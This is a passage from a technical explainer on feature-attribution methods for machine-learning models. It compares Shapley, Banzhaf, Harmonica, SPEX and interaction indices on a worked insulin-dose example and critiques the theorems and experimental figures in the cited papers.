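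| How the formula is chosen | Formula | Dose for A, B, C (model: 4) | Patterns exactly right | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fit with at most one signal removed | 2 + 0.5A + 0.5B + C | 4 | 5 | 0.75 |
| fit with at most one signal kept | 1.5A + 1.5B + 3C | 6 | 5 | 0.75 |
| most patterns exactly right | 1.5A + 1.5B + 2C | 5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Shapley fit | A + B + 2C | 4 | 2 | 0.375 |
| equal weights (Banzhaf) | 0.5 + A + B + 2C | 4.5 | 4 | 0.125 |

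The five formulas differ in where their errors fall. The formula with the smallest mean squared error is wrong for the actual patient, and the one that is right most often is off by one unit for that patient.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same for the insulin model because it has no interaction among all three signals, and both methods split a two-way interaction equally between the two features. The values differ for larger interactions. The simplest example is a model that outputs 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature changes the output only when the other two are already present, which happens in one of the four subsets of the other features, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. Its Shapley value is 1/3 because it comes last in a third of the orders in which the features can be added.

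The three Shapley values add up to the model's output of 1, but the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4, so Banzhaf values are not complete in general, though they are for the insulin model. The formula from the equal-weight fit, −1/4 + (A + B + C)/4, gives 1/2 for the full input and −1/4 for the empty one, even though the model's output is never negative. Its mean squared error over all eight patterns is 1/16. The Shapley formula, (A + B + C)/3, is exact for the full and empty inputs, but its mean squared error is 5/24, more than three times as large. That is also worse than the error of 1/8 from a formula that always returns 0.

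A low average error is not always what a user wants, so this result is less damaging to Shapley values than it looks. Suppose a model outputs 1 only when all ten features are present, which is one of 1,024 patterns. The equal-weight fit has a very small average error, but it gives that pattern an output of about 0.01. If a user asked about that input, the fit would miss nearly all of the output to be explained, whereas the Shapley values give each feature 1/10 and so add up to the full output of 1.

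The problem gets worse as the number of features grows. With 50 features, only about two in a billion patterns have at most five features removed, so a fit that counts every pattern equally hardly depends on what happens near the original input. Marichal and Mathonet allow other weightings by assuming that each feature is present with some chosen probability, independently of the others. A feature's weight in the best additive fit is then its average marginal contribution under those probabilities. If each insulin signal is present with probability 0.9, the fit is 1.62 + 0.6A + 0.6B + 1.2C. It gives 4.02 units for the full input, close to the correct 4, but 1.62 units for no signals.

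Truthfulness therefore depends on the choice of weights as well as the choice of readable terms. The formula that is truthful under equal weights may not be the best one near the original input, where Zhang and colleagues usually measure errors. Solving some least-squares problem is also weak evidence that a set of attributions is good. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kernel SHAP and a method called PolySHAP solve different regression problems but produce the same Shapley values.

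### The uncertainty principle

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems as quantitative versions of the Impossible Trinity. The first counts differences without regard to their size. Let I₀ be the share of patterns for which the model f and the explanation g give different outputs, and let D₀ be the number of Fourier coefficients in which they differ. If f and g are not the same function, then

I₀ × D₀ ≥ 1.

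This follows from a known result about any non-zero function h on the 2ⁿ patterns. The number of patterns where h is non-zero, multiplied by the number of its non-zero coefficients, is at least 2ⁿ. Gur and Tamuz (2012), in *Testing Booleanity and the Uncertainty Principle*, derive it from an entropy inequality related to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. It can also be proved directly. Let M be the largest absolute value of h, and suppose h is non-zero on a share p of the patterns and has k non-zero coefficients. Each coefficient is an average of h with some signs changed, so its absolute value is at most pM. M is also the absolute value of a sum of the k non-zero coefficients, some with their signs changed, so M is at most k × pM. Dividing by M shows that kp is at least 1, which is the result. Taking h = f − g gives the theorem.

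The truthful insulin formula is wrong for half the patterns and differs from the model in two coefficients, those of ac and bc. Multiplying the fraction of wrong patterns by the number of differing coefficients gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the smallest possible product. The formula 1.5A + 1.5B + 2C is wrong for a quarter of the patterns and differs in four coefficients, so its product is also 1. SHAP's formula is wrong for three quarters of the patterns and differs in three coefficients, so its product is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25.

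The mathematics is right, but Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of it is doubtful. They introduce D₀, which they call the inconsistency value, as a distance between two explanations, but in the theorem it is the distance between the model and a single explanation. A method that returns the truthful formula for every pattern is perfectly consistent, yet D₀ is still 2. Both factors in the product measure how the explanation differs from the model, one by patterns and the other by coefficients, so the theorem does not describe a trade-off between accuracy and consistency.

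One could instead apply the theorem to two explanations, such as the formulas A + B + 2C and 1.5A + 1.5B that SHAP gave the doctor. They differ in four coefficients and for seven of the eight patterns, which gives 4 × 7/8 = 3.5. D₀ then does measure inconsistency, but the inequality no longer includes the model, so it can't relate inconsistency to accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues consider counting too strict and prefer squared differences. But when all patterns have equal weight, by Parseval's identity, the root-mean-square error between f and g equals the distance between their coefficients. What Zhang and colleagues call error and inconsistency are then the same number, so there is no trade-off between them.

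Gur and Tamuz also prove a result that is more informative about the accuracy of short formulas. Suppose the model answers only yes or no, coded as 1 and −1, and the explanation is a sum of at most k parity terms. If the explanation ever takes a value other than 1 or −1, it does so, and is therefore wrong, for at least 2/(k + 2)² of the patterns. An additive formula with 20 features has 21 terms, so the bound is about 0.4%. For additive formulas, a simple argument gives a much stronger bound. If two features have non-zero weights, switching them on and off with the others fixed produces at least three different sums, and at most two of these can be 1 and −1. The formula is therefore wrong for at least a quarter of all patterns, whatever the model is. This applies only if the sum itself has to equal the model's answer, not to rules that compare the sum with a threshold.

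### The trade-off theorem

The second theorem divides the patterns into N parts and explains each part i with its own interpretable function gᵢ. Let ḡ be the average of these functions. The total error is the sum over all parts of the distance between f and gᵢ within part i. The total inconsistency is the sum over all parts of the distance between gᵢ and ḡ within part i. Each distance is a root-mean-square distance, except that the sum of squares is divided by the total number of patterns instead of the number in the part.

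Within each part, going from f to gᵢ and then from gᵢ to ḡ can't be shorter than going straight from f to ḡ. Adding up the parts gives the first half of the theorem:

total error + total inconsistency ≥ sum over the parts of the distance from f to ḡ.

Zhang and colleagues then try to replace the right-hand side with a quantity that doesn't depend on the chosen explanations. Let g† be the single interpretable function with the smallest mean squared error, which for the insulin model is 0.5 + A + B + 2C. Their argument uses two steps, neither of which holds in general. The first states that the sum for ḡ is at least the corresponding sum for g†, and the second that the sum for g† equals the distance between f and g† over all patterns.

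The equality fails when the insulin patterns are divided into those with C and those without. In each part, g† is off by half a unit for two patterns, so its distance from the model is √(0.5/8) = 0.25. The two distances add up to 0.5, but the distance over all eight patterns is √0.125, or about 0.354, because the squares of the distances add, not the distances themselves. The step before the equality can also fail, because g† minimises the sum of squares over all patterns, not the sum of the distances for the parts. If one part contains only the full input and the other contains the remaining seven patterns, the distances for g† add up to about 0.483. The formula 0.75 + 0.75A + 0.75B + 1.75C, which is exact for the full input, has a smaller sum of about 0.433.

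The final lower bound is still true, and the proof is easy to repair. By the triangle argument, the sum of the distances over the parts is at least the distance over the whole. The distance from f to ḡ over the whole is at least the distance from f to g†, because no readable function is closer to f than g†. So the total error and the total inconsistency add up to at least the distance between the model and its best consistent explanation. For additive explanations of the insulin model, that distance is about 0.354.

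The repair works only if ḡ is itself readable. This is true when the readable functions form a subspace, as additive functions do, because a subspace contains the averages of its members. But the version of LIME described earlier allows at most K non-zero weights, and the average of two such formulas may have more than K. The average may then be closer to the model than any formula the method could return. In that case the bound holds with g† chosen from all additive functions, including those with more than K non-zero weights.

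Under the bound, a method can sometimes reduce its error without becoming less consistent. For example, a method that answers "0 units" for every pattern is consistent but very inaccurate, and replacing its answer with g† reduces the error without adding inconsistency. Error and consistency trade off only when the total is near the minimum.

Another difficulty is that different pairs of formulas can have the same total inconsistency. In the insulin model, v equals 1.5A + 1.5B when C is absent and 3 + 0.5A + 0.5B when C is present, so using one formula for each part gives a total inconsistency of zero. But each formula can be written in many ways, because a term in C adds nothing where C is absent and can be replaced by a constant where C is present. The table shows three pairs that give the same doses wherever the method uses them.

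| Formula used without C | Formula used with C | Average | Total inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5A + 1.5B | 3 + 0.5A + 0.5B | 1.5 + A + B | 1.5 |
| 1.5A + 1.5B | 0.5A + 0.5B + 3C | A + B + 1.5C | about 1.18 |
| 1.5A + 1.5B + 2C | 1 + 0.5A + 0.5B + 2C | 0.5 + A + B + 2C | 0.5 |

The total inconsistency depends on what each formula would give outside its own part, where the method never uses it. Adding a large enough multiple of C to the first formula would make the total as large as one likes without changing any dose the doctor sees. Among pairs with no error for this division, the last pair has the smallest possible total, and its average is g†. Squaring the distances before adding them, then taking the square root of the sum, would give this pair a total of 0.354, exactly the lower bound. Measuring both totals this way would also make the theorem's disputed equality true.

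SHAP recalculates its weights for each of the eight patterns, so each pattern is its own part and the total error is zero. If absent features get a weight of zero, the total inconsistency is about 3.54, ten times the lower bound. But SHAP's explanation for a patient with only A and B doesn't include a weight for C, and zero is only one possible value for it. If the missing weights are instead chosen to minimise inconsistency, the total inconsistency falls to about 0.71, with no change to the weights SHAP reports.

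## Methods that accept some error and some inconsistency

SHAP makes no errors if it recalculates its weights for every pattern of removed features, but it may then use as many formulas as there are patterns. The truthful formula stays the same for every pattern but gives some wrong outputs. Zhang and colleagues propose one method for estimating the truthful formula and several that use a few formulas, which gives up some consistency for greater accuracy. All of these methods are based on Harmonica, an algorithm that Hazan, Klivans and Yuan published in 2017 for choosing the settings of a learning algorithm.

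### Harmonica

Calculating the truthful formula exactly takes all 2ⁿ outputs. Harmonica estimates it from a sample in three steps.

1. Draw T patterns at random, keeping each feature with probability ½, and run the model on each pattern.
2. List the readable parity terms, for example all those with at most two features, and choose their coefficients α_S to minimise Σᵢ [Σ_S α_S χ_S(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]² + λ Σ_S |α_S|.
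3. Return the sum of the terms with these coefficients as the explanation.

The first part of the expression is the squared error on the sample. The second is the LASSO penalty on large coefficients, which sets many of the small ones to exactly zero. Without it, the regression might have no unique solution, because there can be more terms than samples. With 50 features, there are 1,276 terms with at most two features and 20,876 with at most three. The penalty also shrinks the remaining coefficients, so the result is only approximately truthful.

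Harmonica has an error guarantee if the squared coefficients of the model's unreadable terms add up to at most ε/4 and the absolute values of all its coefficients add up to at most s. A sample of roughly (s²/ε) × log |C| patterns, where |C| is the number of readable terms, is then enough to bring the mean squared error down to ε with a fixed probability. Because of the logarithm, the required sample size grows slowly with the number of readable terms. With 50 features, allowing three-feature terms multiplies |C| by 16 but log |C| by only 1.4.

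In the insulin model, if pairs are readable, there are no unreadable terms and s is 5. If only single features are readable, the squares of the unreadable coefficients add up to 0.125, so the guarantee applies only when ε is at least 0.5. That is four times the error of the truthful formula and more than the error of SHAP's formula, which is 0.375. The guarantee is therefore useful only for models that are already close to the readable class.

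Zhang and colleagues don't consider this a strong assumption. They argue that a model with much of its weight on other terms is hard to interpret anyway, so no method could explain it consistently. But the assumption also excludes some simple rules, such as a model that outputs 1 only when ten features are all present. About 95% of that model's variance lies in parity terms with three or more features.

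They also test a simpler method, Low-degree, which estimates each coefficient separately as an average over the sample. They say it needs a sample size proportional to 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for Harmonica, but ε is the error of a single coefficient in the Low-degree formula and the mean squared error of the whole explanation in the Harmonica formula. When both use mean squared error, the sample size grows as 1/ε for both methods. Harmonica's advantage is that its sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of terms, whereas the bound for Low-degree grows slightly faster than the number of terms. In their tests on film reviews, Harmonica was clearly more accurate with the same number of samples.

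### A different formula for each region

Harmonica samples from all patterns, while Harmonica-local samples only from those with a few features removed. On all three datasets Zhang and colleagues tried, Harmonica-local was more accurate than Harmonica within four removals of the input and less accurate far from it. Harmonica's guarantee doesn't apply to Harmonica-local, because the proof requires patterns drawn uniformly from the whole set.

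Harmonica-anchor covers the whole set with k formulas. It picks k patterns at random as anchors, assigns every sampled pattern to the nearest anchor, and runs the regression separately on each group. One can measure the distance between two patterns by counting the features that are kept in one and removed in the other.

The insulin model needs only two additive formulas, 1.5A + 1.5B without C and 3 + 0.5A + 0.5B with it. The doctor has to switch formulas only when C changes. Harmonica-anchor chooses its two anchors at random. It would produce this division if they differed only in C. If they differed only in A, the interaction between B and C would remain in both regions, and the mean squared error would fall only from 0.125 to 0.0625.

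Zhang and colleagues measure the inconsistency of such a method as log k, where k is the number of formulas it uses. With logarithms to base 2, a single formula scores 0, the two insulin formulas score 1, and SHAP, with a different formula for each of the eight patterns, scores 3. A method that recalculates its formula for each of 2^n patterns scores n. This measure depends on the number of formulas but not on how much they differ. A constrained version of Harmonica-anchor therefore adds a penalty for the distance between each formula's coefficients and the average of all k formulas. A larger penalty makes the formulas more alike but increases the error.

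Splitting the patterns into regions also in effect enlarges the interpretable class, as adding pairwise terms did. The two insulin formulas and the instruction to check for C to choose between them form a single rule equivalent to the exact pairwise formula. The rule becomes harder to read as regions are added, and with one region per pattern it is the full table of outputs.

### The 2023 experiments

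Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on three tasks. The first two explained a small convolutional network by removing words from single film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset) and sentences from whole reviews (IMDb). The third used the image classifier ResNet-101 and 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, each divided into 16 patches called superpixels.

They compared Harmonica with six other methods. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give one number per feature. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input instead of removing features. The other three, Integrated Hessians, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, also give numbers to pairs of features. To score a method, they turned its numbers for the original input into a formula and calculated the formula's root-mean-square error over all patterns with at most r features removed, where r is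 called the radius. The table gives the results for a radius of 1 and for all patterns.

| Method | Largest terms | SST-2, radius 1 | SST-2, all | IMDb, radius 1 | IMDb, all | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | single features | 0.1133 | 0.2874 | 0.1228 | 0.2071 | 0.2322 | 0.5113 |
| LIME | single features | 0.0981 | 0.1322 | 0.0624 | 0.0892 | 0.2422 | 0.3261 |
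| SHAP | single features | 0.0792 | 0.2137 | 0.0849 | 0.1671 | 0.1197 | 0.3115 |
| Faith-Shap | pairs | 0.0602 | 0.1616 | 0.0395 | 0.0744 | 0.1238 | 0.2099 |
| Harmonica | pairs | 0.0536 | 0.0991 | 0.0225 | 0.0515 | 0.1290 | 0.1693 |
| Harmonica | triples | 0.0434 | 0.0922 | 0.0175 | 0.0481 | 0.1048 | 0.1566 |
| Harmonica-anchor, 5 formulas | pairs | 0.0201 | 0.0748 | 0.0062 | 0.0204 | 0.0473 | 0.1462 |

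Using several formulas reduced the error most for patterns close to the original input. On ImageNet, five formulas with pairwise terms had 63% less error than one at radius 1, but only 14% less over all patterns. More anchors didn't always help. On SST-2, the error at radius 16 was 0.0715 with five anchors and 0.0726 with nine, perhaps because each regression had fewer samples. Over all SST-2 patterns, the error was 0.0991 with one formula, 0.0748 with five unconstrained formulas, and 0.0851 with the constrained version, which used five anchors and a penalty weight of 1.

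The paper's abstract claims an error "up to 31.8 times lower" than that of other methods. The text attributes this figure to a comparison of Harmonica-anchor, using nine formulas, with Integrated Gradients on ImageNet at radius 1. But the paper reports errors of 0.0430 and 0.2322 for these methods, a ratio of only 5.4. Integrated Hessians has 31.8 times Harmonica-anchor's error, at 1.3681. If the network's output is a probability, as in the text tasks, that error is larger than the whole range of possible outputs, so almost any method would compare well with it. SHAP's error was 2.8 times as high as Harmonica-anchor's.

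The results for the truthful gap, the part of the error that a better choice of readable coefficients could remove, are less reliable. With all terms of up to three features counted as readable, the reported gap on IMDb was 0.174 for third-order Harmonica and 1.390 for SHAP. On ImageNet, the gaps were 0.246 and 2.023. These can't be truthful gaps as the paper defines them, because the gap is part of the mean squared error and so can't exceed it. SHAP's error over all ImageNet patterns was 0.3115, which is about 0.097 when squared, or about one twentieth of the reported gap.

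The mistake is visible in the appendix, which uses the square of the summed coefficient errors instead of the sum of their squares. If two coefficients are each 0.1 too high, this gives a gap of 0.04 instead of 0.02. If one is 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, it gives 0 instead of 0.02. The mistake can make a gap look larger or smaller, so even the ranking of the methods may be wrong. It doesn't affect the interpretation errors in the table above.

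### Was the comparison fair?

Harmonica's formula can have more terms than SHAP's. For 16 superpixels, SHAP's formula has 17 numbers including the constant, while a formula with pairs can have up to 137, and one with triples up to 697. Faith-Shap, which extends the Shapley value to pairs, is a fairer comparison for second-order Harmonica. On ImageNet, Faith-Shap was slightly more accurate at radius 1, with an error of 0.1238 against 0.1290, but less accurate over all patterns, with 0.2099 against 0.1693. Over all patterns, Faith-Shap closed about 71% of the gap between SHAP and second-order Harmonica on ImageNet, 80% on IMDb and 45% on SST-2, so much of Harmonica's lead over SHAP came from allowing interactions.

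The score also favours Harmonica because, over all patterns, it is the square root of the quantity Harmonica minimises, apart from the penalty. SHAP has to be exact for the full input, and the experimenters applied its formula to patterns it was never meant to cover. That is a reasonable test of consistency, which they wanted to measure, but it doesn't show that SHAP performs badly at what it was designed to do.

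At radius 1, the score no longer matches Harmonica's objective, and SHAP sometimes has lower error. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with a smaller network, ResNet-18, SHAP's error at radius 1 was 0.1034 and third-order Harmonica's was 0.1247. At radius 16, which covers all patterns, SHAP's error was 0.2375 and Harmonica's was 0.1319. Results for another network, VGG16, were similar. Only 17 of the 65,536 patterns have at most one superpixel removed, so a random sample of 2,000 contains about 0.5 such patterns on average. Harmonica's estimates near the original image therefore rely on images with about half their superpixels missing.

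A much simpler method, not among those tested, would have beaten them all at radius 1. It is an additive formula that weights each feature by the drop in output when only that feature is removed. The formula is exact for all 17 patterns and needs only 17 runs of the model. The best evidence for Harmonica is therefore its lower error when many features are missing, and the 31.8-fold figure gives little information about that error.

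The choice of baseline also made a large difference. Replacing the removed superpixels with a blurred version of the image, instead of the average pixel value, reduced third-order Harmonica's error over all patterns from 0.1156 to 0.0220 and SHAP's from 0.2357 to 0.0477. Blurring doesn't fully remove a patch, so presumably the network's output changes less and is easier to predict. A low error may therefore reflect weak removal rather than a good explanation.

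### Longer inputs

Harmonica needs a list of every readable term before it starts. With 1,000 words there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so the list soon becomes too long. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the few large coefficients without listing all the candidates. For short inputs, it describes the same LASSO regression on parity terms that Harmonica uses.

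SPEX starts with a structured batch of patterns, 256 in the main experiments. The batch has 256 Fourier coefficients, each of which is the sum of many coefficients of the set function v. If v has only a few large coefficients, most of these sums contain at most one of them. To identify the parity term that a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the batch several times, each time switching a chosen set of features in every pattern between kept and removed. This reverses the sign of any parity term that contains an odd number of the switched features, so each term gets its own sequence of signs. SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code and can therefore identify the term even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. It then subtracts the terms it has found and searches the sums again.

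Kang and colleagues tested the result with a score they call faithfulness, which they took from Zhang and colleagues. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the model's output over all patterns. A perfect explanation scores 1, a constant equal to the average output scores 0, and anything worse than that constant scores below 0. They tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B on DROP and HotpotQA, two sets of questions about written passages. For the questions, v measured how likely the model was to give its original answer after words or sentences were masked.

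| Task | Features per input | SPEX | Banzhaf | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

The last two columns add a comparison missing from the 2023 experiments. Harmonica would estimate Banzhaf values if it used only single-feature terms and no penalty. Banzhaf values have no more terms than SHAP but predict the outputs far better, so the difference in weighting is enough to put SHAP at a disadvantage on this kind of score, even without interaction terms. Kang and colleagues call SHAP's low scores unsurprising, because Shapley values are designed to be complete, not to score well on this measure. Sampling error may also have lowered SHAP's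 scores on the longest inputs.

SPEX's results for long reviews are better evidence than its perfect score on the shortest ones. For inputs of 8 to 11 words, its settings call for 16,128 runs of the model, far more than the 2,048 patterns of removed words that are possible at most. For reviews with more than 1,000 words, SPEX used about 82 terms on average, fewer than the number of words, and accounted for 71% of the variance. But it needed about 43,000 runs to explain a single review, and interactions raised the score by only 0.12 over Banzhaf values.

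Kang and colleagues tested a SPEX explanation with an edit that a person might make. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and the model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. In the explanation, many words in the final sentence, an irrelevant remark about not having stretched, counted against the correct answer. Deleting that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%.

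Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found a regularity in language models that their method, *ProxySPEX*, uses to reduce computation. When a term with several features has a large coefficient, the terms obtained by dropping one of those features usually do too. In 20 examples from each of two tasks, this was true on average for more than 80% of the smaller terms. ProxySPEX runs the model on random patterns and fits a set of small decision trees, which are good at learning such nested interactions. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. In two of the tasks, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the full set of trees.

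ProxySPEX matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth as many runs. Its total computing time was about a third of SPEX's on DistilBERT and a fifth on CLIP, a larger model that compares images with captions. On inputs with up to 512 features, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a LASSO regression on single features. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that the trees do worse when large interactions come without the smaller ones. They also acknowledge that interactions are harder for people to understand than a list of single-feature weights.

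Like Harmonica, SPEX and ProxySPEX produce one formula for all patterns of an input, so they are consistent but not efficient. For Harmonica, a readable formula is one whose terms come from a list fixed in advance. For SPEX and ProxySPEX, it is one with few terms, which they choose using the model's outputs. Limiting the number of terms makes a weaker case for readability than choosing terms that people already understand, because a short formula can still contain a parity of five words that means nothing to a reader.

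Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, apply the same analysis to features inside a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. They keep or remove sets of these features and measure how much of the variation in the model's behaviour comes from interactions above a chosen order. In the insulin model, with all patterns weighted equally, interactions account for 0.125 of the total variance of 1.625, or about 8%.

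In a study of 18 combinations of model and behaviour, Ma and colleagues found that the share due to interactions was lower for the autoencoder's features than for the same part of the model's activity described along rotated axes. How one divides a model's activity into removable parts therefore affects how close its set function is to additive, and so how much accuracy an additive explanation must lose. Interactions still mattered for the autoencoder's features, since adding pairwise terms improved predictions of how new combinations of features would rank in all 18 cases.

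## Allowing interactions into the explanation

No additive formula could match all eight insulin doses, but a formula that also used the products AC and BC could. Products can be added in the same way for any number of features. Let G_k be the set of polynomials of degree at most k, which are weighted sums of a constant and products of up to k features. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if removed. G₁ contains the additive functions, and G₂ adds the pairwise products. Coding a removed feature as −1 instead of 0 changes the coefficients but not the set of functions in G_k.

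The conflict between consistency and efficiency disappears exactly when the set function v belongs to G_k, because one formula from G_k can then be right for every pattern. With k = n, every v belongs to G_k, since a polynomial with 2ⁿ coefficients can match any table of 2ⁿ outputs, but the explanation then has as many numbers as the table it was meant to summarise.

| Largest product allowed | Terms for 10 features | Terms for 20 features |
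|---|---|---|
| single features | 11 | 21 |
| pairs | 56 | 211 |
| triples | 176 | 1,351 |
| four features | 386 | 6,196 |
| all features | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, note that people often consider a model interpretable if its interactions involve at most three features. With 20 features, such a model can have up to 1,351 terms, so it is readable only if most of them are zero.

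However, some behaviour is hard to describe without interactions. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explained a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. In a review containing the words "Never forgot", each word had a negative value by itself, but the pair had a value of +0.818.

### Three interaction indices

An interaction index gives numbers to sets of features as well as to single features. The three main ones start from the same measurement. For two features i and j, and a set T of other features already present, it is

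Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

This is what i adds when j is present minus what i adds when j is absent. For signals A and C in the insulin model it is −1, with or without B. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) interprets a positive average as synergy between the features and a negative one as redundancy. For a larger set S, Δ_S v(T) is the sum of v(T ∪ L) over all subsets L of S, with a minus sign on each term where |S| − |L| is odd.

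**The Shapley interaction index**, which Grabisch and Roubens put on an axiomatic footing in 1999, averages these differences:

I(S) = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T that share no feature with S. The weights come from treating S as a single player who arrives in a random order with the others. For a single feature, the index is the ordinary Shapley value. The insulin model therefore gets 1, 1 and 2 for its signals, −1 for AC, −1 for BC and 0 for AB. These add up to 2 units, though the dose is 4.

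**The Shapley-Taylor index** is complete. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, first fix the largest set size k. A set with fewer than k features gets Δ_S v(∅), its effect when nothing else is present. A set with exactly k features gets

(k/n) Σ Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

with the sum again over the sets T outside S. When k is 1, this is the Shapley value. When k is 2, the insulin signals get 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the pairs AC and BC get −1 each. Those are the coefficients of the exact formula.

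**Faith-Shap** extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP by fitting a polynomial of degree k instead of an additive function. It keeps the same weights on the patterns and still requires the fit to be exact for the empty and full sets. It also returns the exact formula for the insulin model.

The indices differ on a model with an interaction among more than k features. An example, with k = 2, is the model that outputs 1 if three features are all present and 0 otherwise.

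| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total (model: 1) | Complete | Linear, symmetric, zero for null features | Best fit under some weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 | no | yes | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

Faith-Shap gives negative values even though no feature ever lowers this model's output. The −1/6 offsets the pair terms when only two features are present.

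### Why the Shapley axioms no longer pick one index

In the three-feature model, symmetry requires all three features to have the same value s and all three pairs to have the same value p. Completeness then requires 3s + 3p = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. The null-feature axiom doesn't narrow them down because every feature matters. Without pairs, the equation was 3s = 1, which has only one solution. Every set function is a weighted sum of a constant and all-or-nothing models like this one, so linearity extends this freedom to all set functions. The four axioms allow, for example, an index that assigns each feature its Shapley value and every pair zero.

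Each index therefore needs a further requirement. The Shapley interaction index uses a recursive axiom, under which the interaction of i and j must equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus its value when j is always absent. Single features keep their Shapley values, which already add up to the whole output, so completeness fails unless the interactions sum to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues instead require that, for an all-or-nothing model, the index be zero for every proper subset of the model's features that has fewer than k members. In the example, this makes s equal 0 and p equal 1/3. Tsai and colleagues require the index to be the best polynomial fit under some weighting of the patterns, and prove that only Faith-Shap does this while satisfying the four axioms.

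Tsai and colleagues argue that their requirement is the most natural of these, and illustrate it with 11 people working on a task. One person alone produces nothing. A larger group produces one unit per person, minus p for every pair in the group, because people sometimes fail to cooperate. With p = 0.1, Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, while Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair about −0.09. They prefer the negative figure because pairs reduce output. But the positive figure also reflects a real effect, since two people together produce 1.9 units and neither produces anything alone. Shapley-Taylor's formula also correctly gives a lone worker's output as 0, whereas Faith-Shap's gives 0.95.

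The case with p = 0.2 is stronger evidence for Faith-Shap. All 11 people together produce nothing, and Shapley-Taylor gives zero to every person and every pair, even though five people produce 3 units. Faith-Shap predicts about 2.9 units for a group of five.

Estimating Faith-Shap also took fewer runs of the model. On 15-word reviews, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 runs to bring its pair values within a set error, compared with about 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index.

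### Models whose interactions stop at size k

The choice of index matters less than these examples suggest. A generalised additive model of order k is a sum of functions that each depend on at most k features:

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), over sets S with at most k features.

The component functions f_S can have any shape, so a model that adds a jagged function of height to a jagged function of weight still has order 1. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model has order k, then Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k both give the values of the component functions at the input. The result holds if removal follows the marginal rule, or the conditional rule with independent features. With dependent features, the conditional rule can create interactions that the model doesn't have, as in the earlier example of height and weight.

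The three requirements of the Impossible Trinity are then compatible, even if the method recalculates the explanation after every removal. When signal C is removed from the insulin model, a second-order index gives 1.5A + 1.5B, which is the original formula with C set to zero. Outside this class, the requirements conflict again. For the all-or-nothing model, Faith-Shap's pairwise formula gives 1/6 when only two features are present, but recalculating it without the third feature gives zero throughout.

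The theorem also covers Bordt and von Luxburg's own index, n-Shapley Values, where n is the order, written k here. This index corrects the Shapley interaction index to make it complete. At order 2, each feature gets its Shapley value minus half of each interaction it takes part in, so signal C gets 2 + ½ + ½ = 3. For an all-or-nothing model of four features, n-Shapley Values gives each pair 1/3, Faith-Shap gives 3/10 and Shapley-Taylor gives 1/6. These complete indices differ only in how they distribute interactions among more than k features.

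Even an exact formula doesn't settle what a feature is worth by itself, because that depends on how removal is defined. Signal C has a coefficient of 3 when a removed signal is coded as 0, but a coefficient of 1 when it is coded as −1, and both formulas give the right dose every time. Bordt and von Luxburg show more generally that each way of defining removal corresponds to one way of splitting the model into components. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) finds that the null-feature property also depends on the removal rule. Under the marginal rule, Shapley-Taylor is guaranteed to give zero to a feature the model doesn't use, but under the conditional rule it isn't.

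Bordt and von Luxburg also measured how much interaction ordinary classifiers contain. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case according to the most similar known cases, had a very high degree of interaction, although it tended to be less accurate than an additive model. It is still easy to explain by showing those similar cases, so a low polynomial degree is only one way for a model to be readable.

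Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. In a simulation with a checkerboard pattern, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a three-way interaction precisely, but with a practical number of samples they could detect a seven-way interaction without estimating it precisely. Too few samples produced false interactions among smaller sets of features, so raising k can add errors as well as terms to an explanation.

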